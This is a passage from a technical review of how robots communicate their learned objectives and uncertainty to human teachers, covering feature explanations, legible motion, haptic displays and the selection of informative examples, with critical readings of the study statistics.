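Demonstrations of the named feature also became less consistent. When the robot named the laptop, the average distance from it hardly changed, but the standard deviation among participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137. Some people kept a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. The robot had not indicated what it currently believed or what kind of answer it needed. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the name with a picture of the intended behavior.

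The explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and people did not clearly prefer them. Five of the 12 participants liked the explanation best, five liked the rollout best, and two liked the unguided request best. One person who preferred the rollout found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from a description of what the robot had misunderstood.

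The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test how people respond when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. The participants also had not neglected anything themselves, because the robot combined their demonstrations with the same fixed initial set each time. In simulations, the full method worked better than asking about random features, but people's inattention may not follow the simulated pattern. In the model, a person's attention stays constant, but someone might attend to the laptop at the start of a movement and forget it halfway.

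### Naming a feature in an easier question

A teacher who struggled to control the distance from the laptop the first time may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore has the robot generate the behavior and ask the teacher to choose between two trajectories. The robot uses its diagnosis of neglect in two ways.

The robot first corrects its starting belief. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-controlled features, discards what they implied about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual search for informative questions selects trajectories that differ in those features. In simulation, after five questions, the learned reward was 13% better than with the standard method.

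Second, the robot tells the teacher which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it when comparing the trajectories.

Twelve people answered questions about a simulated arm that had not learned about either the laptop or the person. Each of them tried all four conditions, with the starting belief corrected or uncorrected and with or without the explanation. After ten questions, both the correction and the explanation had significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about equally on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. People's average workload was about 17 out of 100 with an explanation and 25 without.

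These results are more encouraging than those for demonstrations, but the explanation again changed how the robot learned as well as informing the teacher. In this method, a robot that gives an explanation sets β to zero for every feature it did not name and chooses its next question on that assumption. The study separated the effect of the explanation from that of the corrected starting belief, but it did not separate the explanation's effect on people's answers from its effect on how the robot used them.

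Focusing on one feature also does more harm as the number of questions grows. If the teacher considers only the laptop, the answers contain no information about how to balance the laptop against everything else. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If the weight on the laptop rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the largest possible weight on uprightness falls from 0.95 to 0.6, even though no answer suggested that uprightness matters less. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse.

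Some participants noticed the problem too. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features. Rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference for explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they have not tested when or how to do it.

### Accepting or rejecting the robot's reasons

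In the methods described so far, the robot names a feature only when it is unsure about it, so a robot confident in a mistaken objective would give no warning. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), the robot explains its current reward function, and the teacher accepts or rejects the explanation.

A self-driving car might learn from trips in which the driver always stopped for a pedestrian walking dogs. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four rules fit the trips equally well. The driver wants the car to stop for a pedestrian or a dog, but if it has learned to stop only for the two together, it may hit a dog that is alone. More trips of the same kind will not expose the error.

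The method, called REVEALE, tests the reward function as follows:

1. The teacher picks a situation from the training data, such as a pedestrian with two dogs.
2. The car reports the reward it assigns to the situation and how much each feature contributed.
3. The teacher accepts or rejects this explanation.
4. After a rejection, the teacher supplies the correct explanation. If that is too hard, the car explains another reward function that fits the data, and the teacher picks the explanation closer to the right reasons.
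5. The car rules out reward functions that conflict with the feedback, and the test repeats until an explanation passes in every chosen situation.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same researchers, gives a sample explanation in which the car assigns 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination and 0.1 to other objects. From the low number for dogs, the teacher can tell that the car may handle badly a situation it has never encountered. The teacher couldn't learn this by watching the car stop correctly for the pedestrian with dogs, since all four rules produce the same behavior there.

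In theory, each comparison between two random explanations rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven comparisons would rule out about 99%. However, real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 comparisons for rewards that were weighted sums and 256 for those that were neural networks.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, including a version of the dog example. The results depended heavily on the form of the explanation. One form was the gradient, which shows how much the reward rises or falls when a feature increases. Another was the saliency map, which shows the size of that change but not its direction. A saliency map looks the same whether getting close to a dog carries a penalty of 0.8 or a bonus of 0.8.

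| Feedback in the dog example | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | −4.19 |
| Comparisons of gradients | −2.01 |
| Comparisons of saliency maps | −15.6 |
| Best possible | −2.00 |

With saliency maps, the car learned that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them, and it did much worse than with no explanations. The coffee robot similarly named the laptop in its sentence but left people to guess what to do about it.

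The feedback in these experiments came from the true reward function, not from people. A person would have to notice that 0.15 is too low for dogs and reject an explanation that otherwise looks reasonable. The method also assumes that the teacher understands the car's features. Mahmud and colleagues plan to try explanations in ordinary language, which would be easier to read but might make a wrong number harder to spot.

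### When naming a feature biases the teacher

When a robot names a feature to direct the teacher's attention, it may also change what the teacher appears to want. If a robot says it is unsure about the laptop, a teacher who never cared about the laptop may assume it should matter and start steering around it. The robot would then learn a preference that its own statement had created. Neither of the studies by Merker and colleagues could have detected this, because the experimenters had told participants that the distance mattered.

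An indifferent teacher who resists the suggestion can still mislead the robot. Suppose one trajectory passes far from the laptop with the cup tilted, and the other passes close to it with the cup upright. A teacher who doesn't care about the laptop will choose the upright cup. But a robot that has just named the laptop assumes that only the laptop influenced the choice, so it concludes that the teacher wants the cup close to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, as Simon did in its feature queries, and an answer of "no" would prevent the mistake.

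If the robot names the wrong feature, the teacher could concentrate on something the robot has already learned and take less care with the feature that needs attention. The robot could also discard good evidence. In simulations of the preference questions, robots that wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected started with worse behavior and needed extra answers to relearn it.

Explaining a model's judgments to people can also bias the feedback they give. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied people who labeled examples for a machine-learning model that explained its judgments. The explanations helped them calibrate their trust and give richer feedback, but also added to their mental work and pulled their answers toward the model's own, an effect called anchoring. This is a particular problem in teaching, because anchoring on a naive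 model can reduce the quality of the feedback (*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, 2023).

REVEALE shows the teacher the robot's estimate before asking for a judgment, so a teacher with no firm view of how much dogs should count might accept 0.15 simply because the car displayed it. The coffee robot leaves less room for this kind of anchoring because it names a feature without giving its current weight. Asking teachers to rank the features before they see the robot's numbers might reduce anchoring, but the simulated feedback could not test this because it came from a fixed reward function that explanations could not influence.

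## Motion and touch that show a robot's goal and confidence

A robot can also show what it is doing by how it moves. When an arm reaches for one of two cups, a teacher may not be able to tell which one it is reaching for until the gripper is about to close. If the movement makes the target clear sooner, the teacher has more time to stop a mistake. The robot can also communicate through touch, since many teachers already have their hands on it.

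### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict when possible targets are close together, because the direct path that people expect may not show which target is the goal until late in the motion.

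Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient motion. A cost C, such as the length of the path, measures inefficiency, and costlier paths are exponentially less likely. Robots make the same assumption about teachers in IRL, but here a person is inferring the robot's goal:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

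S is the starting position, Q is the position the arm has reached, and V_G is the lowest cost of getting from a position to goal G. P(G) is the observer's belief before the arm moves. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The observer's belief therefore changes according to how much closer the arm has come to each goal.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the movement, giving more weight to early moments:

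legibility = Σ (T − t) × P(G* | path up to t) / Σ (T − t)

Here t is the time since the movement began and T is its total duration.

For example, suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the gripper, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right one. It can go straight there, or it can swing out to a point 15 cm to the right at the halfway mark and then come back in. If every 5 cm of path adds 1 to the cost and the observer starts with no preference, the probability of the right cup rises as follows:

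| Distance forward | Direct path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 72% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 95% |
| 40 cm | 98% | 98% |

If the arm moves forward at a steady rate and we sample these five moments, the legibility score is 0.60 for the direct path and 0.69 for the wide one. The wide path is clearer but about 11% longer (45.6 cm instead of 41.2 cm). It is also less predictable, since an observer who already knew the target would consider it only 42% as likely as the direct path.

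An even wider swing, 30 cm to the right, would raise the score further. The probability at the halfway mark would be 96%, but the path would be 56% longer. The model considers only the two cups, whereas a real observer might conclude that the arm was heading for something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how unpredictable a motion can become. In its user studies, legibility increased within this limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

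Legible motion can help people who work alongside a robot. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical collaboration task and reported better performance, smoother collaboration, and higher ratings of trust and comfort. A collaborator mainly needs to know where the arm is going, but a teacher also needs to know the objective behind the movement, which legible motion does not show.

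### Showing a task the robot cannot do

A robot that fails early may stop before its motion has shown anything useful. If a cup is too heavy, the gripper closes on it and nothing more happens. The teacher may not know whether the robot was trying to lift the cup or push it, or whether its software has crashed.

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method for showing what a robot is attempting and why it cannot succeed. The gripper stays at the point of failure while other parts of the robot imitate the movement the gripper would have made. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps hold of it and raises its elbow. If a shelf won't move, the robot leans its body toward it.

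The robot finds this motion by minimizing a cost, which adds up the following term for the elbow, the shoulder and the base:

d(v₁, v₂) = −|v₁| |v₂| (cos θ)ᵏ

Here v₁ is the movement of that body part, v₂ is the movement the gripper should have made, and θ is the angle between them. Large movements in the right direction lower the cost the most, and a higher k gives direction more weight. With k = 3, the value used in the user studies, an elbow movement 60° off the intended direction lowers the cost only an eighth as much as an equally large one in the right direction. A second term keeps the motion smooth.

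More obvious approaches worked less well. When each body part copied what it would have done in a successful attempt, the robot swung sideways instead of appearing to push the shelf. When the robot copied the change in its joint angles, it lowered its elbow while trying to lift the cup.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the timing. In an online study of 60 people comparing different speeds, 58% ranked a fast attempt followed by a slower return as the clearest. Another 60 people found three attempts clearer than one.

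The main study showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new motion, and the other half saw the robot repeatedly back away and return to the point where it had failed. Participants ranked four possible goals, and 95% of those who saw the new motion put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the correct one had an average rank of 2.0 with the new motion and 3.0 with the repeated one. Recognition of the goal improved most in the two pushing tasks. It improved less in the heavy cup task because reaching for a cup already suggests an intention to lift it.

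After seeing both robots, people rated the one with the new motion as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it. But they only watched videos, so the study did not test whether they would give the right help. The method cannot distinguish a shelf that is stuck from a robot that is too weak to move it. It also covers only failures in which the gripper cannot move where it should, so it could not show that a cup had slipped from the robot's grasp or that the robot had failed to see the cup.

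### Whether legible motion improves corrections

If legible motion reveals a robot's goal sooner, teachers should be able to correct mistakes earlier and more accurately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people and a real robot arm in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. The arm picked up colored shapes and tried to place each in the hole of the same color. People watched 64 attempts and pushed the arm toward the right hole whenever they thought it needed help.

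Each person saw one of six versions of the robot, with ten people per version. The versions differed in whether the robot planned to succeed in 25% or 75% of its attempts, and in whether its motion was predictable, legible or illegible. The illegible motion first headed toward holes the robot did not intend to use. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong color, and the other half missed every hole. People believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but its plans were fixed in advance and everyone received the full payment.

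The researchers measured when people made their first correction in each attempt, whether it was necessary, how precisely it placed the shape and how much physical effort it took. They estimated effort from the torque people applied over time. The results for predictable and legible motion were:

| Planned successes | Motion | Time before correction | Path remaining | Correlation of effort and precision |
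|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Predictable | 13.5 s | 14.2% | 0.05 |
| 75% | Legible | 13.6 s | 16.1% | 0.07 |
| 25% | Predictable | 14.3 s | 4.6% | 0.18 |
| 25% | Legible | 14.8 s | 4.4% | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion led people to correct the robot earlier. Legibility also had no significant effect on how often people missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one.

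Learning methods often assume that people put more effort into a correction when they want it to be precise. This relationship was weak throughout, and it nearly disappeared when the less competent robot moved legibly. It was significantly weaker than when the same robot moved predictably. A robot that treated a hard push as a sign of precision would therefore have been more likely to misinterpret corrections to legible motion, though those corrections were not necessarily less precise.

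The robot's competence mattered more than its legibility. People corrected the competent robot earlier than the less competent one, whether the motion was predictable or legible. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the less competent one the benefit of the doubt. People also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% of the less competent robot's. They missed 2.8% of the competent robot's planned failures and 11.3% of the less competent robot's.

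However, these last two rates do not fit the study's other numbers. The less competent robot planned about 1,440 failures and 480 successes across its 30 supervisors. At the reported rates, people would have corrected it about 1,290 times, but the paper lists 1,411 corrections. Swapping the two rates for missed failures gives 1,409, so the labels may be reversed. That would mean people missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. Either way, legibility made no significant difference.

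People may have gained little from legible motion because they waited so long to intervene. Even with the competent robot, the arm had on average covered about 85% of its path before people corrected it, and by then its target was probably clear however it moved. The failures that missed the holes also ended near the correct hole, so exaggerating the movement might not have made the error easier to see.

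With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Some of its significant results may also be overstated, because the analyses of timing and effort treated about 1,950 corrections as independent even though many came from the same person. The study is still the most direct test of whether legible motion improves corrections, and its results do not support the idea. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey describes an analysis in which communication is not worthwhile if it can barely improve performance or if people struggle to understand the signal. A longer path that does not change when or how teachers intervene would not be worthwhile for the first reason.

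### What a teacher feels through the arm

A teacher who pushes a moving arm can learn something about its plan from the way it pushes back. Many arms behave as if a spring connected them to their planned path:

force = K × (planned position − actual position)

If the stiffness K is 100 newtons per meter, a teacher holding the arm 10 cm off its path feels a pull of 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour. The direction of the pull shows which way the planned path lies. But designers often keep the stiffness fixed, so the arm can resist just as firmly when its confidence in the path is low as when it is high. When a teacher guides an arm through a demonstration, the arm usually supports its own weight and yields to the teacher's hands, so the teacher feels almost nothing of what the arm has learned.

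Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2021), in *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, added this missing information with a sleeve of inflatable plastic pouches around the robot's arm. The sleeve inflates when the robot is unsure what to do and deflates when it is confident:

pressure = 1 + 2u

The pressure is in pounds per square inch (psi), and u is the robot's uncertainty, from 0 to 1. When u is 0.5, the pressure is 2 psi. The robot can estimate u from how much several learned policies disagree, as in the chair-assembly study. A deflated sleeve therefore means that the policies agree, though they may all be wrong.

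In a test with ten people, the smallest pressure difference they could reliably feel around 2 psi averaged 0.23 psi. On the robot's scale, that is the difference between 50% and about 61% uncertainty. The participants touched a stationary pipe with no time limit, so a teacher moving a robot arm might need a larger difference.

Another ten people then taught a robot arm three tidying tasks. The researchers had trained the robot on everything except the beginning or the end of each task. People first guided it through the whole task to find out where it was unsure, then demonstrated only the part they thought it needed. They did this with the sleeve around the arm, with a similar inflatable display on the table, and with a monitor showing the robot's uncertainty as a percentage.

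With the sleeve around the arm, people spent less time on the second demonstration than with the display on the table or the monitor, and the robot's uncertainty fell further. They also found the right part of the task more accurately than with the display on the table, but not significantly more so than with the monitor. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues think the sleeve worked better than the monitor because people did not have to stop and look up, so they paused less often during their demonstrations.

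The sleeve therefore seems to have improved people's demonstrations more than their understanding of where the robot needed help. The study also measured the robot's confidence after the lesson, not how well it then performed the tasks. Some people had trouble accepting the signal when the robot was unsure about the first step. One asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?"

### Signaling which feature needs attention

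A single pressure can show that the robot needs help but not what kind. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, used three pressures for three features of a mock welding task: the tool's height, its angle and its distance from the edge of the table. The robot prompted the teacher to focus on different features at different points along the path.

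The researchers compared two ways of arranging the signals. In the first, each section of the arm had its own signal, so a teacher had to feel the base, the middle and the end to check all three. In the second, each section had three inflatable rings, so the teacher could feel every signal in one place. When ten people tried the arrangements on stationary pipes, they identified the highest pressure 96% of the time with the signals spread out and 93% with them together, but they took longer with the signals spread out, about 15 seconds compared with 12.

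During actual teaching, keeping the signals together worked better. Twelve people demonstrated the welding task once without feedback and then with each arrangement and a monitor. The researchers measured how much closer each later demonstration came to the ideal path:

| Feedback | Teaching time | Improvement in the demonstration | People's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals at each point on the arm | Shorter than with the monitor | About the same as with the monitor | 8 |
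| One signal per section of the arm | Not significantly different from signals together | Less than with signals together | 0 |
| Monitor | Longest | About the same as with signals together | 4 |

People using the spread-out signals often had to let go of the arm and move their hands, which disrupted their demonstrations. When the signals were together, people could keep holding the arm and watching the task. The advantage over the monitor was again speed, as the demonstrations were about equally good. The researchers chose at random when the robot would ask about each feature, so the study shows that people can follow such requests while moving an arm, but not that a robot would make the right ones.

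### Combining touch with augmented reality

A sleeve on the robot's arm is less useful when the teacher mostly watches and only occasionally intervenes. For the chair-assembly study at Virginia Tech, Habibian and colleagues moved the inflatable pouches to a wristband, so teachers could feel them without touching the robot. They paired the wristband with the augmented-reality headset that marked the robot's next waypoint.

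The wristband used a simpler signal than the sleeve. It inflated to 3 psi when the arm approached a waypoint for which the networks' recommendations had a standard deviation above 0.45, and was deflated otherwise.

The headset and wristband together led to the smallest errors, but only the monitor significantly raised people's reported trust compared with motion alone. The researchers did not test the wristband and headset separately, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from touch.

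Habibian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mullen and colleagues (2021) that did test the two kinds of device separately. A headset showed what the robot had learned, and a wristband vibrated when the robot was unsure. Teams of people and robots performed better with both devices than with either alone.

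## Choosing examples of behavior that reveal the objective

A run of the coffee task reveals little about how much weight the robot puts on distance from the laptop unless the laptop is beside the shortest path. The robot could work out which situations reveal the most about its objective and show what it would do in them, instead of waiting for them to come up.

### Reversing inverse reinforcement learning

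*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) presents a way to choose these situations. The method reverses the roles in IRL, so the person infers the robot's reward weights by watching it. The robot already has its weights, θ*, and searches for situations in which its best behavior would lead the person to infer them.

The method assumes that the person starts with a belief P(θ) about what the weights might be and revises it after each example:

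P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × P(ξ₂ | θ) × …

Here ξ₁ is the trajectory the robot shows in the first situation, ξ₂ the one in the second, and so on. P(ξ | θ) is how likely the person would consider trajectory ξ to be if the robot's weights were θ.

Suppose a self-driving car is assertive, but its passenger thinks it is equally likely to be assertive, moderate or cautious. The car first changes into an empty lane. A car with any of the three styles would do this the same way, so each style keeps its probability of 33%. Then the car has to merge where another car is close, and it speeds up and cuts in ahead. The passenger gives this path a likelihood of 1 for an assertive car, 0.37 for a moderate one and 0.05 for a cautious one. These add up to 1.42, so the probability that the car is assertive rises to 1 / 1.42, or about 70%.

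The robot chooses its examples in advance, one at a time:

1. It computes its own best trajectory in each available situation.
2. It predicts what the person would believe after seeing each one.
3. It adds the situation that would give θ* the highest probability.
4. It repeats the search from the new belief, until it has ten examples or no further example would help.

In the driving example, a second merge just like the first would raise the probability of the assertive style to 88%. A different situation, with likelihoods of 1, 0.14 and 0.05, would raise it to 95%, so the robot would choose that one. This is called greedy selection because the robot picks the best next example at each step without planning the whole sequence. The resulting sequence is close to the best possible one if every θ starts out equally likely and each example simply rules some of them out.

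Huang and colleagues tested the method with an objective they had fixed beforehand. A robot that is still learning could use its current estimate as θ*, including any mistakes. The coffee robot would then look for a table on which it passes close to the laptop despite having a short detour available, because its teacher needs to see that behavior. But the method assumes that the person already knows which features matter, and a teacher who has not thought about the laptop may not notice how close the arm came.

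### How precisely people infer

The robot's choice of examples depends on how it expects people to judge them. If it assumes they make exact inferences, P(ξ | θ) is 1 when trajectory ξ is a best possible trajectory for objective θ and 0 otherwise. A single example then eliminates every θ for which another path would be even slightly better. A computer can make that judgment, but a person watching a car cannot tell the ideal path from one a few centimeters to the side.

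Huang and colleagues therefore tried approximate models. These measure a distance d between the path the person saw and the path that would have been best under θ. In the deterministic version, the person rules out θ if d is above a threshold τ and otherwise keeps it. In the probabilistic version, θ becomes gradually less likely as the distance grows:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λd)

The likelihoods in the merge example come from this formula, with λ = 1 and distances of 0, 1 and 3 car lengths. The same merge would leave other observers with different beliefs:

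| Observer | Assertive | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Deterministic, with a threshold of 2 car lengths | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Probabilistic, with λ = 1 | 70% | 26% | 4% |

A robot that assumed an exact observer would stop after this one merge. If it assumed either of the other two observers, it would keep looking for a situation where assertive and moderate driving differ.

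The researchers measured distance in three ways:

- **Reward:** the reward that the observed path would lose, by the standards of θ, compared with the best path for θ. A person who judges this way keeps the cautious style in mind if cutting in would cost a cautious car little. The probabilistic version is equivalent to the noisily rational model that robots use to interpret their teachers.
- **Euclidean:** the average gap between the two paths over time. A person who judges this way confuses paths that look alike.
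- **Strategy:** zero if both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinite if they do not. The deterministic and probabilistic versions are then identical, which leaves five approximate models in all.

### What people learned from the chosen examples

The test took place in a driving simulator with 21,216 possible situations, each with three lanes and one other car. When the other car was in the way of a merge, the self-driving car could merge ahead of it or behind it. It could pass a slower car or stay back, and it could escape a tailgater by changing lanes or speeding up. In many other situations the two cars did not interact. The self-driving car's objective combined five features, including distance from the other car, acceleration and turning, and put fairly little weight on staying far away from the other car.

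The exact model chose just one example, a situation in which every other candidate objective would have produced a slightly different path. The approximate models chose more. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could name the car's two possible goals at the end. Each person watched the examples from one model, then saw six new situations with four possible paths in each. For each one, they picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored their rating and a wrong answer scored its negative, so people lost fewer points for a mistake when they were unsure.

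Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference. The best one combined Euclidean distance with a deterministic threshold, and people who saw its examples scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (p = .025). The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores across the conditions (r = 0.03), so it does not explain the difference.

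To test whether choosing examples works better than letting people watch whatever happens, the researchers showed another 33 people the car in eight random situations and kept 28 of them in the analysis. They generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of median informativeness, so that the set would not be unusually informative or uninformative. The examples chosen by the best approximate model worked better than this sequence, but not significantly (p = .23). The example chosen by the exact model seemed to work worse than random ones.

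### Why seeing one strategy misled people

People's mistakes suggested what the observer models had missed. People did well in a test situation if they had already seen the car use the strategy that was right for it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car cut in ahead of another car tended to expect it to cut in every time.

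The car's objective led it to merge ahead of the other car or behind it, depending on that car's position and speed. An observer who had inferred the weights and planned with them would expect it to switch between the two. People seem instead to have generalized from the maneuver they saw. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may have learned the car's policy directly, or first guessed its strategy and then filled in the details. The same thing could happen with the coffee robot. If its objective gives moderate weight to avoiding the laptop, it goes around the laptop when the detour is short and passes close when the detour is long. A teacher who sees the robot only when it goes around may conclude that it will always keep its distance.

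The researchers therefore added a reward for strategy coverage, the number of different strategies that the examples include:

score = P(θ* | examples) + w × number of strategies shown

The weight w starts at 0, so the robot first shows the examples that are most informative according to the observer model. Once another such example would add little, w becomes 1 and the robot adds examples of the strategies it hasn't shown yet. The researchers also made a random sequence with one situation from each strategy. They tested this sequence and the robot's examples on 63 new people and kept the data from 53 of them.

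| Comparison of people's scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model and exact inference | .025 |
| Best approximate model and random examples | .23 |
| Random examples with coverage and random examples | .159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage and random examples | .049 |

Only the combination of the observer model and coverage beat random examples, and only narrowly. None of these results has a p-value below .0125, the threshold under a standard correction for four comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the last result significant "modulo compensating for multiple hypotheses". For the first result, they picked the best of five approximate models and then compared it with exact inference using the same people's answers, so a model that was just lucky would also have looked good. The overall effect of coverage, which they report as marginal (p = .07), is uncertain too, because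 the paper's F statistic of 1.82 would give a p-value of about .18. The reported .07 would be right if 1.82 is actually a t statistic.

Each method also produced a single fixed sequence, so the study compared particular sets of examples as much as the methods behind them. The evidence that a one-sided set of examples misleads people is stronger. For each test situation, the researchers counted the helpful examples people had seen, making the count negative if people had seen only the opposite strategy. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores in that situation. The researchers devised the measure after seeing the pattern, though, so it may fit their data better than new data.

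Some evidence suggests that people do reason about rewards when the features are easy to see. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots on small grids, where colored shapes stood for things such as mud and recharging stations. Twenty-five of them had to explain their predictions in writing, and 15 of those reasoned mainly about the rewards and penalties attached to the shapes. One wrote, "[I'm] testing my theory of green's value". Only two mainly copied earlier examples. The 15 also predicted the robots better than most of the others did, but the groups they outperformed had two to four people each. People are also more likely to reason this way about a path through colored squares than about a video of traffic.

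### Showing the moments with the most at stake

A simpler method does without any model of what the person believes. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments in which a wrong action would cost the robot, or in their case a game-playing agent, a lot of future reward. They define the importance of a state s using the agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

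A state's importance is the difference between the expected values of the agent's best and worst actions. In Pac-Man, an agent next to a ghost might expect to score another 400 points if it turns away and 50 if it goes straight on, so the state's importance is 350. In an empty corridor, the two values might be 410 and 400, a difference of 10. The program runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, each as a 40-step clip so that viewers can see the context. Since the five can be very similar, a second version of the program compares each new moment with the most similar one in the collection and replaces the old one only if the new one is more important. A less important moment can then stay if it shows something different.

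The researchers trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and asked people to choose which of two should play for them, with a bonus for picking the better one. Among 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent looked reckless, taking more risks early in the game. In a second study with 48 people, the more varied clips raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

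People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one of the first study's comparisons, they chose better with the selected clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary do not know what it leaves out.

Asking people to choose between two agents mainly tests whether they can see which is more skilled. The method has a serious weakness for finding mistakes in an objective, because it uses the agent's own estimates to judge which moments are important. A coffee robot that gives the laptop no weight expects the same reward whether it passes near the laptop or far from it. The method would therefore leave that moment out as unimportant, even though it is the one the teacher most needs to see. Amir and Amir recognize the general problem and propose combining the estimates of several agents.

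Other papers describe further limits of choosing examples by importance. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can look alike if they act similarly in the most important states, such as when escaping danger. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the use of similar "critical states" to adjust people's trust, but argues that the difference in value should not be the only criterion. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) objects that methods based on importance ignore what the person already believes, so they may show a clip of something the person already knows.

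### Letting people request examples

A person who knows what they are unsure about can ask to see it. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built an interface in which people set up a situation, for instance by moving the robot or removing an obstacle, and ask what the robot would do there. Twenty-four people used it to learn about three simulated robots. One did rescue work, one moved through a room with numbered doors, and one sorted recycling. People could see 25 steps of behavior for each robot, and got them in one of three ways:

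- **Chosen for them:** the greedy method of Huang and colleagues picked every example.
- **Requested:** people designed every example themselves.
- **Mixed:** people divided the 25 steps as they liked between their own requests and short sequences chosen by a new algorithm.

Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's next action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives. The way they got their examples had no significant effect on their predictions (p = .17) or rankings (p = .22). It did affect how they rated the experience, though the effect was barely significant (p = .049). The largest difference the researchers highlight was for the recycling robot, where people got 90% of the predictions right with the mixed method, compared with 68% with the greedy method. However, each person used a different method for each robot, so each of these groups had only eight people. The mixed method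 also used a different algorithm, which plans several examples ahead, and added quiz questions, so the result does not show how much being able to ask helped on its own.

People who designed all their own examples did about as well as those with the mixed method. Qian and Unhelkar think that people may know the gaps in their own understanding better than the algorithm can predict them. In the survey, 92% rated the requested examples as important to their learning, and three-quarters wanted both kinds, in proportions they could choose themselves. One person said that requesting examples let them test a hypothesis about the robot's priorities.

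Requests depend on the person having such a hypothesis. The teacher in the coffee task forgot about the laptop during the demonstrations, and would have little reason to move it around the table when testing the robot. An algorithm that considers objectives with different weights on the laptop could show examples with it in different places without being asked. Combining examples the algorithm chooses with ones the person requests therefore makes sense for teaching, though this study is too small to show that it works better. Later methods also test people between examples to find out what they have missed.

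### Learned policies and physical robots

The greedy method needs reward weights and a set of alternatives to choose examples, while the importance method needs Q-values. A diffusion policy has none of these, so researchers would have to estimate them or choose examples another way.

One possibility is to compare two versions of the policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people who corrected a simulated agent as it collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and marked the actions they would have changed. The software then proposed whichever of several policies trained in advance agreed best with the corrections so far. In a control group that had to accept every proposal, about a third of the proposals failed to improve the agent's average performance.

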